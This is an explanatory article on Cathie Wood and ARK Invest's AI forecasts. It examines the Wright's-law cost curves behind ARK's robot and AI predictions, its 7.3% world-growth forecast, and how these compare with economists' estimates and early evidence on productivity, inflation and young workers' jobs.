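# Cathie Wood's AI growth forecasts and her views on AI regulation

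## Who is Cathie Wood, and how does ARK Invest make its forecasts?

Cathie Wood (born 1955) is an American investor who founded and runs ARK Invest (ARK), a fund manager in St. Petersburg, Florida. ARK manages about $30 billion in funds that invest in companies working on new technology. Its long-range forecasts have made Wood one of the best-known optimists about artificial intelligence (AI). The firm expects AI and a few related technologies to push economic growth above 7% a year by 2030, and Wood has argued that it is too early to regulate AI heavily. Much of ARK's forecasting starts from an old observation about aircraft factories, that a product gets cheaper at a steady rate as manufacturers make more of it.

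Wood studied finance and economics at the University of Southern California. Her mentor there was Arthur Laffer, a professor of hers and an economist who advised Presidents Reagan and Trump. Through him she got a job in 1977 as an assistant economist at Capital Group, a large investment firm. She moved to New York in 1980 to join Jennison Associates, another fund manager, and stayed 18 years as chief economist, analyst and portfolio manager. She co-founded a hedge fund in 1998 and moved to AllianceBernstein in 2001, where she managed $5 billion in funds built around broad economic themes.

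At AllianceBernstein, Wood proposed a set of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Most ETFs copy an index, but she wanted hers to pick companies whose technology might overturn an industry. AllianceBernstein judged the idea too risky, so she left and founded ARK in 2014. The ARK Innovation ETF (ARKK) became its flagship fund. ARK hires scientists and programmers as well as financial analysts, and many of its hires have no Wall Street background. It looks for shares it projects will double in value over five years.

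### "Big Ideas" and the five platforms

ARK's main publication is a yearly research report called "Big Ideas". The tenth edition (ARK Invest, 2026), released on 21 January 2026, covers 13 topics, from AI to reusable rockets. Wood presents the report, but her staff do most of the work. In ARK Invest's recorded talk *Big Ideas 2026 Overview*, she credits analysts by name for their parts of the report. Brett Winton, ARK's chief futurist, presents the opening chapter on economic growth. Sam Korus, a director of research, and Akaash TK, a research associate, present the robotics chapter.

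The report groups technologies into five "innovation platforms", which Winton lists in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration* as AI, robotics, energy storage, public blockchains (the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies) and multiomics (the large-scale reading of DNA, RNA and other biological data). Some of the groupings are a little odd, with reusable rockets under robotics and self-driving cars under energy storage.

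To qualify, a technology must be falling steeply in cost, have a good business case in several industries, and be able to support further inventions. Quantum computing does not meet the first requirement. Winton points out that Google, the leader, took four years to double its number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), and he doubts that quantum computers will break standard encryption before the mid-2040s.

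ARK also claims that the platforms speed one another up, which it calls convergence. Winton gives the example of data centres in orbit. AI needs computing power, and rockets can lift solar-powered chips into space, which ARK thinks could raise demand for reusable rockets 60-fold over its earlier estimate. ARK's analysts score how much each technology is likely to raise growth in each of the others, and the combined score rose 35% in a year. The score records the analysts' expectations and doesn't measure the links in the economy, so the rise means only that they have become more confident about those links.

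### From a falling price to a market

An early ARK forecast for industrial robots illustrates the method. Korus (2017), in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, used past prices and production to find that costs had dropped by roughly half each time the total number of robots ever made doubled. He extended that trend to forecast a price below $11,000 by 2025. Boston Consulting Group expected about $24,000 because it thought the cost of materials would stall the decline. Korus replied that manufacturing would change too, and that 3D printing could cut the use and weight of materials by up to 75%.

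Korus then used sales from the 2010s to estimate how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. From this, he forecast that companies would buy 3.4 million robots in 2025 at the lower price, up from about 380,000 in 2017. Multiplying the 2025 figure by the lower price gives a market of about $37 billion a year.

ARK has applied the same approach to batteries, electric vehicles and AI chips. Fortune (2023) observed that many of the conclusions in "Big Ideas" depend on the first step, the cost curve, and Wood describes it as the foundation of ARK's strategy. In a podcast interview with ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, she said ARK looks for innovation that follows Wright's law.

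### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, published the regularity in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. In symbols:

C(x) = C(1)·x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units ever made, C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost per unit once x units have been made, and b is a positive number that differs from product to product. When x doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), so it falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which engineers call the learning rate.

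At a learning rate of 20%, roughly the figure that Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives for solar panels, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Ten doublings multiply total output by 1,024 and reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original. The early doublings come quickly because they need few units, which is why ARK concentrates on young technologies. Going from 1,000 units to 2,000 takes only a thousand more, compared with a million more to go from one million to two million.

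ARK Invest's *What is Wright's Law?* defines cost as the average over every unit made so far, not the cost of the latest one. The two fall at the same percentage rate, but the latest unit is cheaper. At a 20% learning rate, it costs about 68% of the running average once production is large. A forecaster who mixes up the two definitions will get the price level wrong even if the rate of decline is right.

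ARK's forecast for humanoid robots shows how much depends on the learning rate. According to Krasnova, who summarised "Big Ideas 2026" for the financial site Oninvest, ARK expects robots comparable to Tesla's Optimus to come down to $20,000–25,000 over time. Fortune (2026) reported that Western pilot models cost $90,000–100,000 each to build. Using the midpoints of these ranges, the table gives the growth in total output needed to cut the cost from $95,000 to $22,500 at four learning rates. Three of the rates come from ARK's work. ARK Invest cites 15% for early aircraft, ARK Invest (2024) uses 28% for batteries, and Korus used 50% for industrial robots.

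| Learning rate | Product it comes from | Cost left after ten doublings | Growth in total output needed to go from $95,000 to $22,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Early aircraft | 20% | about 470-fold |
| 20% | Solar panels | 11% | about 88-fold |
| 28% | Batteries | 4% | about 21-fold |
| 50% | Industrial robots | 0.1% | about 4-fold |

These calculations are rough because they treat a maker's cost and a buyer's price as the same thing, but the gap between 4-fold and 470-fold is far too wide for that to explain. The term "humanoid robot" also covers different products. The Chinese firm Unitree already sells its G1 for $13,500, well under ARK's price, but Unitree's robots have gone mostly to research, development and entertainment, while ARK's forecast concerns a machine that can do useful work.

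The second step is to estimate demand. In *How ARK Is Thinking About Humanoid Robotics*, Korus (2024) looked for the prices at which a factory would profit from using a robot. At $16,000 (an illustration, not a forecast), the robot would need to be only a little over 5% more productive than a human worker. For homes, Winton estimates that a family would pay about $20,000 a year over a robot's five-year life, or $100,000 in total. That is several times the forecast price, so by ARK's numbers nearly every household that could raise the money would want one.

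The third step produces the headline figure. In ARK Invest's *Robotics*, Korus estimates the market for humanoid robots at $26 trillion a year, split about equally between factories and homes. For factories, he takes $32 trillion of world manufacturing output and assumes that robots double productivity and that their makers capture 35% of the gain. For homes, he takes 2.8 billion workers, 2.3 hours of unpaid housework a day and an average wage of $12 an hour, and values free time at half the wage. These inputs give about $11 trillion for factories and $14 trillion for homes. Korus states $13 trillion for each, so the totals are close. The total is a ceiling because it assumes that capable robots do all of this work. ARK chose every factor in the calculation, and halving the productivity gain alone would cut the total by $5.6 trillion.

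### Where the method needs judgement

Learning rates change. ARK's 2024 battery chart shows lithium iron phosphate cells taking market share from nickel-rich ones, and ARK acknowledges in a note beside it that changing chemistries make forecasting harder. The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a unit. For AI chips, ARK counts computing power, measured against a 2014 Nvidia chip, rather than the number of chips sold.

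Wright's law also ties cost to output rather than time, so a price forecast for 2030 requires a production forecast. Bank of America expects annual humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune. At a steady growth rate, that totals about 2.4 million robots. If 25,000 existed before 2026 (a guess, though Korus mentions "tens of thousands" of humanoids and four-legged robots), a 20% learning rate would bring the $95,000 machine down to about $22,000 by the end of 2030, within ARK's range. If makers ship only a quarter as many robots, the machine would cost about $34,000.

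The industrial robot forecast seems to have gone wrong in this way. Steady growth from 380,000 sales in 2017 to 3.4 million in 2025 would have meant more than 12 million robots sold in those eight years. Yet Korus, presenting the 2026 report, put all sales since the 1960s at 7 million. If a cost curve depends on output, an error in the output forecast makes the cost forecast wrong too. In Morningstar's interview *Cathie Wood*, Wood conceded a similar error about self-driving cars, saying ARK had been "too aggressive on autonomous mobility".

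For humanoid robots, ARK extends its method from forecasting costs to forecasting capabilities. Akaash TK estimates that humanoid work is about 200,000 times as complex as driving a robotaxi. He plots how Tesla's driving software improved as the company used more computing power to train it, then extends the line. In the robotics talk, he uses this to forecast commercial humanoids by 2028. In a July post, ARK Invest (2026) predicts that Optimus will match human performance "by the end of the decade", provided that computing and hardware keep improving. ARK also describes a serious obstacle in the post. Robots learn from data gathered at work, but they must already be fairly reliable before anyone can put them to work. One company's progress in driving software is thin evidence for such a large extrapolation, and this is probably the weakest part of the robot forecast.

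### Does making more cause the price to fall?

Wright's law has a rival in Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate per year. In the podcast episode *Wright's Law*, Winton discusses an article he called "Moore's Law Isn't Dead, It's Wrong. Long Live Wright's Law." The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice. If total output x grows at a constant rate g, so that x is proportional to e^(gt), then Wright's formula makes cost proportional to e^(−bgt). Cost then falls by a constant percentage each year, as Moore's law predicts.

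In 2013, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six forecasting formulas on cost and production records for 62 technologies, using the earlier years to predict the later ones. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. This supports ARK's first step, at least as a forecasting rule, but doesn't show whether production drives the fall in cost or the two merely move together.

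Wartime production can help separate them, because an army at war orders what it needs regardless of price. RethinkX's *Disruption and Moore's Law, part 1* describes how Oxford researchers did this using American military production from the Second World War. Growth in total output accounted for about half of the fall in cost, and other changes over time accounted for the rest. If the same split held for robots with a 20% learning rate, each doubling of production would by itself cut costs by only about 11%. A rush to build factories would then lower prices more slowly than the plain formula predicts. In an interview with Ball (2013) for *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*, Farmer drew the more hopeful conclusion that if output does lower costs, governments can speed up a useful technology by encouraging its growth.

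### What ARK stands to gain

ARK has a financial interest in its forecasts. It earns fees on the money in its funds, so it gains when investors believe that AI companies will grow. Its funds also own shares in the companies it writes about. Wood says that start-ups use ARK's estimates of market size in their presentations to investors, and ARK runs a fund that invests in private companies. These interests don't make the estimates wrong, but they are a good reason to check the inputs, which ARK, to its credit, often publishes.

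Tesla is the clearest case of ARK publishing price forecasts for a stock it holds. ARK's latest forecast, from October 2026, puts the shares near $4,400 in 2031, according to EconoTimes' *ARK Invest Assigns 80% of Tesla's 2031 Enterprise Value to Robotaxis* (2026). ARK attributes 80% of Tesla's enterprise value that year to robotaxis, which are still a small business.

ARK also invests in the leading AI laboratories. According to Lange (2026), in *ARK Invest CEO Democratizes Access to OpenAI and Anthropic Through Blockchain Fund*, the ARK Venture Fund, whose shares do not trade on an exchange, owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and ARKK holds a $173 million stake in OpenAI. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, ARK bought nearly a million shares on the first day, worth almost $91 million at the close on 19 November, according to International Business Times' *Cathie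 Wood Buys Nearly 1 Million Anthropic Shares On IPO Day* (2026). One of ARK's funds sold 33,430 shares of the chipmaker Nvidia in the same session. Anthropic's price fell more than 10% on its second day of trading. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, quotes Wood as saying, "We're climbing a wall of worry," a stock-market phrase for prices rising despite bad news.

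## What does ARK predict about AI, growth and jobs?

In "Big Ideas 2026", ARK forecasts that the world economy will be growing by 7.3% a year in 2030, after inflation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose forecasts governments and investors use widely, expects 3.1%. *The Great Acceleration* (Winton, 2026) shows both numbers at the end of a chart of world growth that starts in 100,000 BC. Some of Wood's other growth figures are for the United States alone.

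ARK is less consistent about when growth will reach 7%. In his talk for ARK Invest, Winton says growth will average more than 7% over the second half of the decade. In ARK Invest's overview, Wood says it will accelerate towards 7% or more by 2030. Five years at 7.3% would make the world economy 42% larger. If growth instead climbed evenly from 3.1% in 2025 to 7.3% in 2030, the economy would be 31% larger, compared with 16% at a steady 3.1%. An economy doubles in about 10 years at 7.3% and about 23 years at 3.1%.

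Wood expects US nominal growth (before removing inflation) of 6–8% a year over the next few years. In her new-year letter, *Cathie Wood’s 2026 Outlook* (2026), she adds productivity growth of 5–7%, workforce growth of about 1%, and inflation between −2% and +1% to get this figure. By May, on the Milken Institute panel *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026), she was forecasting 6–8% in real terms (after removing inflation). The two forecasts agree only if inflation is close to zero, which is roughly what she expects.

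Wood argues that technology has changed the pace of growth before. World growth averaged 0.6% a year in the 400 years to 1900 and about 3% in the 125 years since, after railways, electricity, telephones and the combustion engine arrived. She calls a further rise to 7% conservative because five technology platforms are developing at once. But the rise to 3% is the only such change with decent records, and those inventions took decades to spread. It shows that growth can change pace, but it is little evidence that growth can more than double within five years.

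### Investment and cheaper AI

ARK's causal argument starts with spending. Downing and Soja (2026) estimate in *AI Infrastructure* that investment in data-centre systems reached about $500 billion in 2025, roughly two and a half times the average for 2012–2023. They forecast that it will reach $1.4 trillion a year by 2030. Wood expects investment in all five platforms to rise to 12% of GDP. She puts the current level at about that of the car boom of the early 1900s, which reached 3–4% of GDP. She puts the railway boom at 5–6%.

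According to Winton, this investment could by itself add 1.9 percentage points a year to world growth over the next decade. That is about right if Wood's 12% is correct, because a rise from 4% to 12% of GDP in five years, with no cuts in other spending, would add nearly 2 points a year. Data centres would supply only a small part of the investment, since $1.4 trillion is about 1% of world output. The rest would have to come from software, robotaxis and the other platforms. An investment boom adds to growth only while spending keeps rising, so once it levels off, further growth has to come from what the new equipment produces.

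That leaves 2.3 of the 4.2 percentage points between ARK's forecast and the IMF's. Winton attributes them to better returns on the new capital and to other innovations as they take effect, but he doesn't say how much each contributes, so more than half of the extra growth is hard to check.

The next step in the argument is that AI is getting cheaper. AI companies charge developers by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. Downing and Soja track the price of the cheapest model that beats a fixed score on an index of AI ability. It fell from $28.90 per million tokens to $0.10, a drop of more than 99%. For a fixed standard of coding, the price fell 91% between April and December 2025. Meanwhile, usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, grew 25-fold from December 2024.

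At the Milken panel, the author Sebastian Mallaby objected that costs can hardly be falling when AI companies' capital spending is "off the charts". Wood replied that she meant the cost per unit, which falls under Wright's law as output grows. Both can be true, since total spending rises when demand grows faster than the unit price falls. Many customers also don't see the 99% drop in their bills. Soja points out in ARK Invest's *AI Productivity* that the price of the best models has stayed fairly stable, while the price of last year's level of performance has fallen steeply.

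### Fifty minutes a day

ARK bases its case for an office productivity boom on a short calculation. Downing and Soja (2026), in *AI Productivity*, assume that ChatGPT saves each user 50 minutes a day. They value that time at $47, using a median wage of $56.50 an hour for American knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information). A $20 monthly subscription would therefore pay for itself in about half a day.

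The 50-minute figure comes from a study by OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT and has ARK as an investor. Even if the figure is right, it measures time saved, not output. ARK values every saved minute at the full wage, which assumes that workers spend it on something equally useful and that someone wants to buy the result. Some workers will go home earlier or answer more email instead, which adds little or nothing to GDP.

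The calculation also gives a one-off gain. A worker who does eight hours' work in seven hours and ten minutes is about 12% more productive. Spread over five years, that is about 2.2% a year for people who use the tool and spend all the saved time working, or about 1.1% if they spend half of it working. To keep growth high after that, AI has to save more time every year. ARK expects it to, and notes that the tasks AI agents could complete reliably grew during 2025 from those that would take a person 6 minutes to those that would take 31.

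At the Milken panel, Wood instead pointed to what customers pay for AI. She said ARK's staff had moved from $20 subscriptions to $200 ones, and that Winton would pay $2,000 a month because his AI agent does an assistant's work. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion in December to $30 billion in April. These payments are better evidence of value than an estimate of minutes saved, but they don't show how much of that value becomes extra output.

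ARK forecasts global spending on software, which is now about $1.4 trillion a year and has grown 14% a year over the past decade. Downing and Soja give three scenarios for the next five years. They don't define "automation", but it presumably means the share of knowledge work that software takes over.

| Scenario | Automation | Value created | Software spending in 2030 | Growth in spending per year | Growth in knowledge jobs per year | Cut in working hours |
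|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate investment | 31% | $22 trillion | $3.4 trillion | 19% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Accelerated investment | 61% | $57 trillion | $7 trillion | 37% | 3.2% | 8% |
| Rapid mass adoption | 81% | $117 trillion | $13 trillion | 56% | 1.3% | 20% |

The spending forecasts depend heavily on the assumption that software companies capture 10% of the value they create. In the accelerated scenario, a share of 5% would cut annual spending growth from 37% to about 25%, while a share of 20% would raise it to about 55%. Changing this assumption affects the forecast almost as much as moving from the lowest scenario to the highest. At the Milken panel, Mallaby and the technology analyst Benedict Evans doubted that AI developers would have much power over prices, because customers can easily switch between similar models.

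The value figures are harder to believe. Soja expects knowledge workers' wages to total just over $45 trillion in 2030 if past trends continue. Employers couldn't save more than that even if software replaced every one of those workers, yet ARK estimates that AI would create $57 trillion of value in the accelerated scenario and $117 trillion in the rapid one. Most of the $117 trillion, which is about the size of the world economy in 2025, must therefore be additional output or benefits to customers that GDP leaves out.

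ARK expects AI agents to handle more than $8 trillion of consumers' online shopping in 2030 and to generate about $900 billion in commerce and advertising revenue. Much of that spending would happen anyway through ordinary websites, so this forecast is more about which companies will earn the money than about economic growth.

### Robots and unpaid housework

GDP includes a cleaner's wages but not the hours a family spends cleaning its own home. Winton estimates that the labour of maintaining an average American owner-occupied home and caring for the people in it is worth about $68,000 a year. Only about $2,600 of that appears in GDP, as payments to people such as electricians and housekeepers.

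Winton estimates that a household robot would add about $62,000 a year to GDP. The family would pay $20,000 a year for the machine and $3,600 to run it. He adds $31,000 because he assumes that the owners would spend half of their freed time in paid work, and $7,100 for jobs that nobody would otherwise do, such as sorting the sock drawer. With a robot in each of 90 million homes, American GDP would be about 20% larger. If robots reached 80% of homes in five years, annual growth would rise from 2–3% to 5–6%.

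Half of this gain depends on how people use their free time. The unpaid work is worth about one full-time salary per household, so Winton assumes that every household takes on roughly another half-time job. If the owners rest instead, the robot adds about $31,000 to GDP. Most of the $23,600 that families pay for the robot and its running costs also covers work they used to do themselves, so measured GDP rises even though that work was already being done.

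Robotaxis would work the same way. Winton values unpaid driving in the United States at more than $4 trillion a year. Passengers would pay for some of that driving, at a discount, and could work or watch Netflix on the way.

Household robots would probably arrive too late to contribute much to the 2030 growth forecast. ARK expects humanoids to match human performance only around the end of the decade, and Winton expects the big investment in them to come in the 2030s. Most of the jump to 7.3% would have to come from data centres, software and robotaxis, which his chapter covers in much less detail.

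### Changes from earlier editions

Since 2023, ARK has lowered one of its broadest forecasts. According to Fortune, the 2023 edition predicted that the market value of companies behind disruptive technology would grow 40% a year, to $200 trillion by 2030. In the 2026 edition, Winton expects growth of 35% a year from 2025, and thinks innovation will make up more than 60% of the value of world markets by 2030. By his count, the value of innovation grew 20% a year between 2020 and 2025, so growth would have to speed up sharply to meet even the lower forecast.

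ARK has expanded its forecasts for AI agents. JikGuard's *ARK Invest's Big Ideas 2025* (2025) reports that ARK's 2025 edition forecast that agents would make employees more productive. The 2026 edition includes dollar forecasts for agents that shop and agents that work. Wood describes data centres in orbit as a fairly new idea for the firm. ARK has also become more confident about Tesla's robotaxis. It now expects them to cost 50% less to operate than those of Waymo, Google's sister company, compared with an earlier estimate of 35% less.

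### Falling prices and what GDP misses

Wood expects AI to bring inflation down, possibly below zero. She reasons that wages are a large part of companies' production costs. In the third quarter of 2025, American hourly wages rose 3.2% over the year and productivity rose 1.9%, so the labour cost of each unit of output went up only 1.2%. If productivity grew 5% a year and wages rose at the same rate as before, that cost would fall by nearly 2%, and competition would push companies to cut prices.

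Austan Goolsbee, a US Federal Reserve official, replied at the Milken panel that expectations can have the opposite effect. People who expect to be richer soon spend more now, and companies build data centres because share prices are high. If this spending comes before the productivity gains, the economy can overheat. He said the Federal Reserve held off raising interest rates while the productivity boom of the 1990s was a surprise, then raised them repeatedly once everyone expected it.

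The disagreement is largely about timing, which Wood has misjudged before. She told the panel that ARK's mistake in 2021 was failing to see that the supply shock would last three years. Winton's forecast implies that world prices will rise by nearly 2% a year to 2030, with nominal GDP growing 9% a year and real GDP just over 7%.

Wood also argues that GDP is a poor measure of these gains. For example, ARK estimates that a one-time cure for hereditary angioedema, a rare disease that causes dangerous swelling, would save the health system $11 million per patient, and Wood thinks the maker could charge about $3 million for it. The patient would be far better off, but recorded health spending would fall by $8 million. GDP also leaves out the pleasure of a free evening or a tidier house, which Winton counts separately from the robot's $62,000.

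Wood has a point, but GDP can also overstate gains in ways that favor ARK's forecast, such as when a family starts paying for housework it used to do itself. Statisticians adjust for falling prices when they calculate real growth, but they have more trouble accounting for free services, better quality, and cures that end years of treatment. ARK's 7.3% is a forecast of GDP as statisticians measure it, so benefits they don't measure can't count toward it.

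### Jobs and the Citrini scenario

ARK accepts that AI will displace some workers. In her January letter, Wood wrote that higher productivity might slow hiring and push American unemployment from 4.4% to 5% or more in the short term. But she rejects the idea of mass unemployment and calls AI one of the greatest opportunities for entrepreneurs in history. She argues that someone who loses a job can ask ChatGPT or Grok to help turn an unmet need into a business. She also expects new jobs in space and in digital property. She believes AI will create more jobs than it displaces, but she doesn't estimate either number, so her prediction is too general to check.

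In its July post on robots, ARK Invest also notes that the American labour market kept expanding between about 1950 and 2000 as automation spread and productivity rose. It blames the later weakness in labour force participation mostly on ageing and globalisation. ARK considers the risk of displacement real, especially during short transitions, but expects robots mainly to make workers more productive and to create kinds of jobs that nobody can picture yet.

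This has happened before, which is a fair reason to doubt predictions of permanent mass unemployment. Wood's own examples are less reassuring. She says that 90% of start-ups fail, which makes starting a business a risky substitute for a salary. She also cites Tether, which issues a digital dollar, as an example of how productive new companies can be. By ARK's estimate, it delivered $50 million per employee. A company like that can add a lot to output while hiring very few people.

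In ARK's software scenarios, the number of knowledge workers grows by 1.3% a year even when automation reaches 81%, so there would be about 7% more of them after five years. But each would work 20% fewer hours, so total hours would fall by about 15%. To avoid layoffs, employers would have to shorten everyone's working week, but they could instead keep the week as it is and employ fewer people.

That possibility is central to a scenario that alarmed investors in February 2026. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written with the investor Alap Shah, imagines a memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic collapse. By then, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 high, as Asianet Newsable reported. The essay opens with a statement that it is a scenario, not a prediction. Share prices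 still fell, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this was the first AI selloff partly caused by a work of fiction.

The collapse in Citrini's story comes from AI working well. Companies replace white-collar staff with AI agents, and their profit margins rise at first. The people who lost their jobs then stop spending, and because the American economy depends on consumers, the damage spreads to companies that had nothing to do with AI. Cutting costs makes sense for each company, but together the companies remove their own customers. In the Bloomberg interview *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), Shah proposed taxing windfall gains from AI to cushion the job losses.

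Wood answered on X on 24 February. According to Finviz, she wrote that ARK expected an explosion in entrepreneurial activity, a productivity boom, faster real growth and much lower inflation than expected. She thought the short-term disruption should lead to better times "IF individuals harness powerful AI tools" to meet needs and open up markets. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, went further and criticized the essay for ignoring basic macroeconomics, as Lichtenberg reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026).

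Wood and Citrini agree that AI will be very capable but disagree about what happens to the money it saves. In Wood's account, lower prices leave households with more to spend, and new companies hire the people that old ones lay off. In Citrini's, the income goes to too few people, too quickly, for their spending to replace the lost wages. Cheaper goods would help anyone still earning, but they don't replace a salary or lower a mortgage payment. Wood's case therefore depends on how quickly displaced workers find new work, which she leaves largely up to them with a capitalised "IF".

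## How do the forecasts compare with other estimates and with events?

Few economists expect growth close to ARK's forecast, even if AI improves very quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public. The economists' median forecast was that the US economy would grow 2.5% a year after inflation in 2025–2029, just above the 2.4% of the previous five years. Wood forecasts 6–8% for the United States.

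The survey also covered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. The table shows each group's median growth forecast, overall and assuming the rapid scenario.

| Group | Growth per year, 2025–2029 | Same, with rapid AI progress | Growth per year, 2045–2049 | Same, with rapid AI progress |
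|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The gap between ARK's forecast and the economists' is a little smaller than it looks, because the economists' figures are five-year averages and ARK expects growth to build up towards 2030. If US growth climbed evenly from 2.4% in 2025 to 7% in 2030, it would average about 4.2% over 2025–2029. That is within the economists' range of 1.2% to 5.5% for the rapid scenario. But Wood expects growth of 6–8% to last, and even for the late 2040s in that scenario, the economists saw only about a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%.

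Wood also expects faster productivity growth than the economists do, at 5–7% a year. Their median forecast for 2030 was 2% a year, or 3.2% with rapid progress, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

The survey's researchers contacted 4,866 experts but ended up with 121, and only two of the economists came from the group they had picked for being well known, such as Nobel Prize winners. The survey closed in February 2026, so the 14% is probably out of date after a year of fast progress. A higher figure wouldn't close the gap with ARK, though, because the economists expect only 3.3% growth even if the rapid scenario comes true.

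### Why the estimates differ

One of the lowest estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024, he calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year, or less than 1% over a decade, to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. He multiplied the share of tasks AI can help with by the share worth automating, the saving in labour costs, and labour's share of total costs. He thought most of the tasks AI could help with were low in value or beyond what it could do reliably.

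His estimate now looks outdated. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the same framework to new experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut task time by 8%. It estimates that AI would raise productivity by about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. The estimate makes the generous assumption that automation stays profitable because AI costs so little compared with professional wages, but it leaves out any speed-up in scientific research. Adding that 1.8% to the current growth rate of about 2% would bring productivity growth to just under 4%, still below Wood's range.

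Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, bases her model on what companies are spending. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and may invest twice that in 2026, which makes sense only if they expect much higher profits. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) reports that productivity in the AI sector may have to nearly triple to justify the spending. In the mildest version of the model, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, AI adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, or roughly one point a year. Versions with faster growth require further booms, and Windfall Trust treats them as unlikely extremes. The model takes the companies' optimism as its starting point, so it can't show whether they are right.

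Some models allow for growth well above ARK's 7.3%. If AI can do both ordinary work and research, extra output pays for more computers, which do more work and produce more ideas. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who in 2024 put the chance of such "explosive" growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy. ARK expects a much smaller acceleration, but within five years.

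The forecasts depend most on how much work AI speeds up and how quickly companies adopt it. Suppose AI makes half of all work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. Work that took 100 hours now takes 55, so the same labour can produce about 1.8 times as much. If adoption takes 10 years, that adds about 6 percentage points to annual growth. If it takes 30 years, it adds about 2. If AI speeds up only a fifth of the work, adoption over 10 years also adds about 2 points. Even if AI did its half of the work instantly, output could only double, because the other half, which economists call a bottleneck, would still take 50 hours.

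In a survey by Karger and colleagues, most of the disagreement about long-run growth remained even when people assumed the same level of AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) instead attributes the wide spread of forecasts mainly to AI researchers expecting AI that matches people in every area, which most economists don't. The economists in the survey mainly expected slow adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. ARK has a good case that AI is improving quickly, but it needs a much better case that companies and households will adopt it quickly.

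### What AI has added to growth so far

AI has improved much faster than the economy has grown. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. It gives OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. Yet it finds that AI's effect on overall productivity is still small, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

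Adoption alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce large gains. Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* reports that more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mostly general-purpose tools for jobs such as administration and sales. The gains so far are limited, and although the firms expect larger ones over the next three years, they don't expect their selling prices to fall significantly. This counts against Wood's view that AI will bring inflation down. In the United States, Carollo and colleagues found that demand for memory chips and other data-centre parts had pushed headline inflation up.

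Spending on data centres has also raised American output by less than the amount spent. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate the effect of spending on computers, communications equipment and data centres above its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Furman assumes that 75% of it went on imports, which add to other countries' output. The total gain is about 0.6% when the estimate includes the stock market boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend. These gains built up over about two years, so the effect on annual growth is smaller. The estimates also leave out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman calls "debatable and not large".

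Imports matter less for ARK's forecast because it covers the whole world, and a chip made in Taiwan counts towards Taiwan's GDP. Even if all the extra American spending counted towards some country's GDP, it would come to about 0.35% of world output, while Winton expects investment in all five platforms to add 1.9 percentage points to world growth every year. Other countries are building data centres too, but investment would still have to grow far faster than it has to match that forecast.

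### Young workers

The clearest sign of AI in employment data is among people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 19% behind that of their peers in less exposed jobs, compared with about 15% a year earlier. It found no comparable gap among older workers and no widespread displacement.

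The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young people AI has put out of work. Leng Mou (冷眸, 2026), writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists several of the study's own cautions: the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, part of it began before generative AI was widespread, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys.

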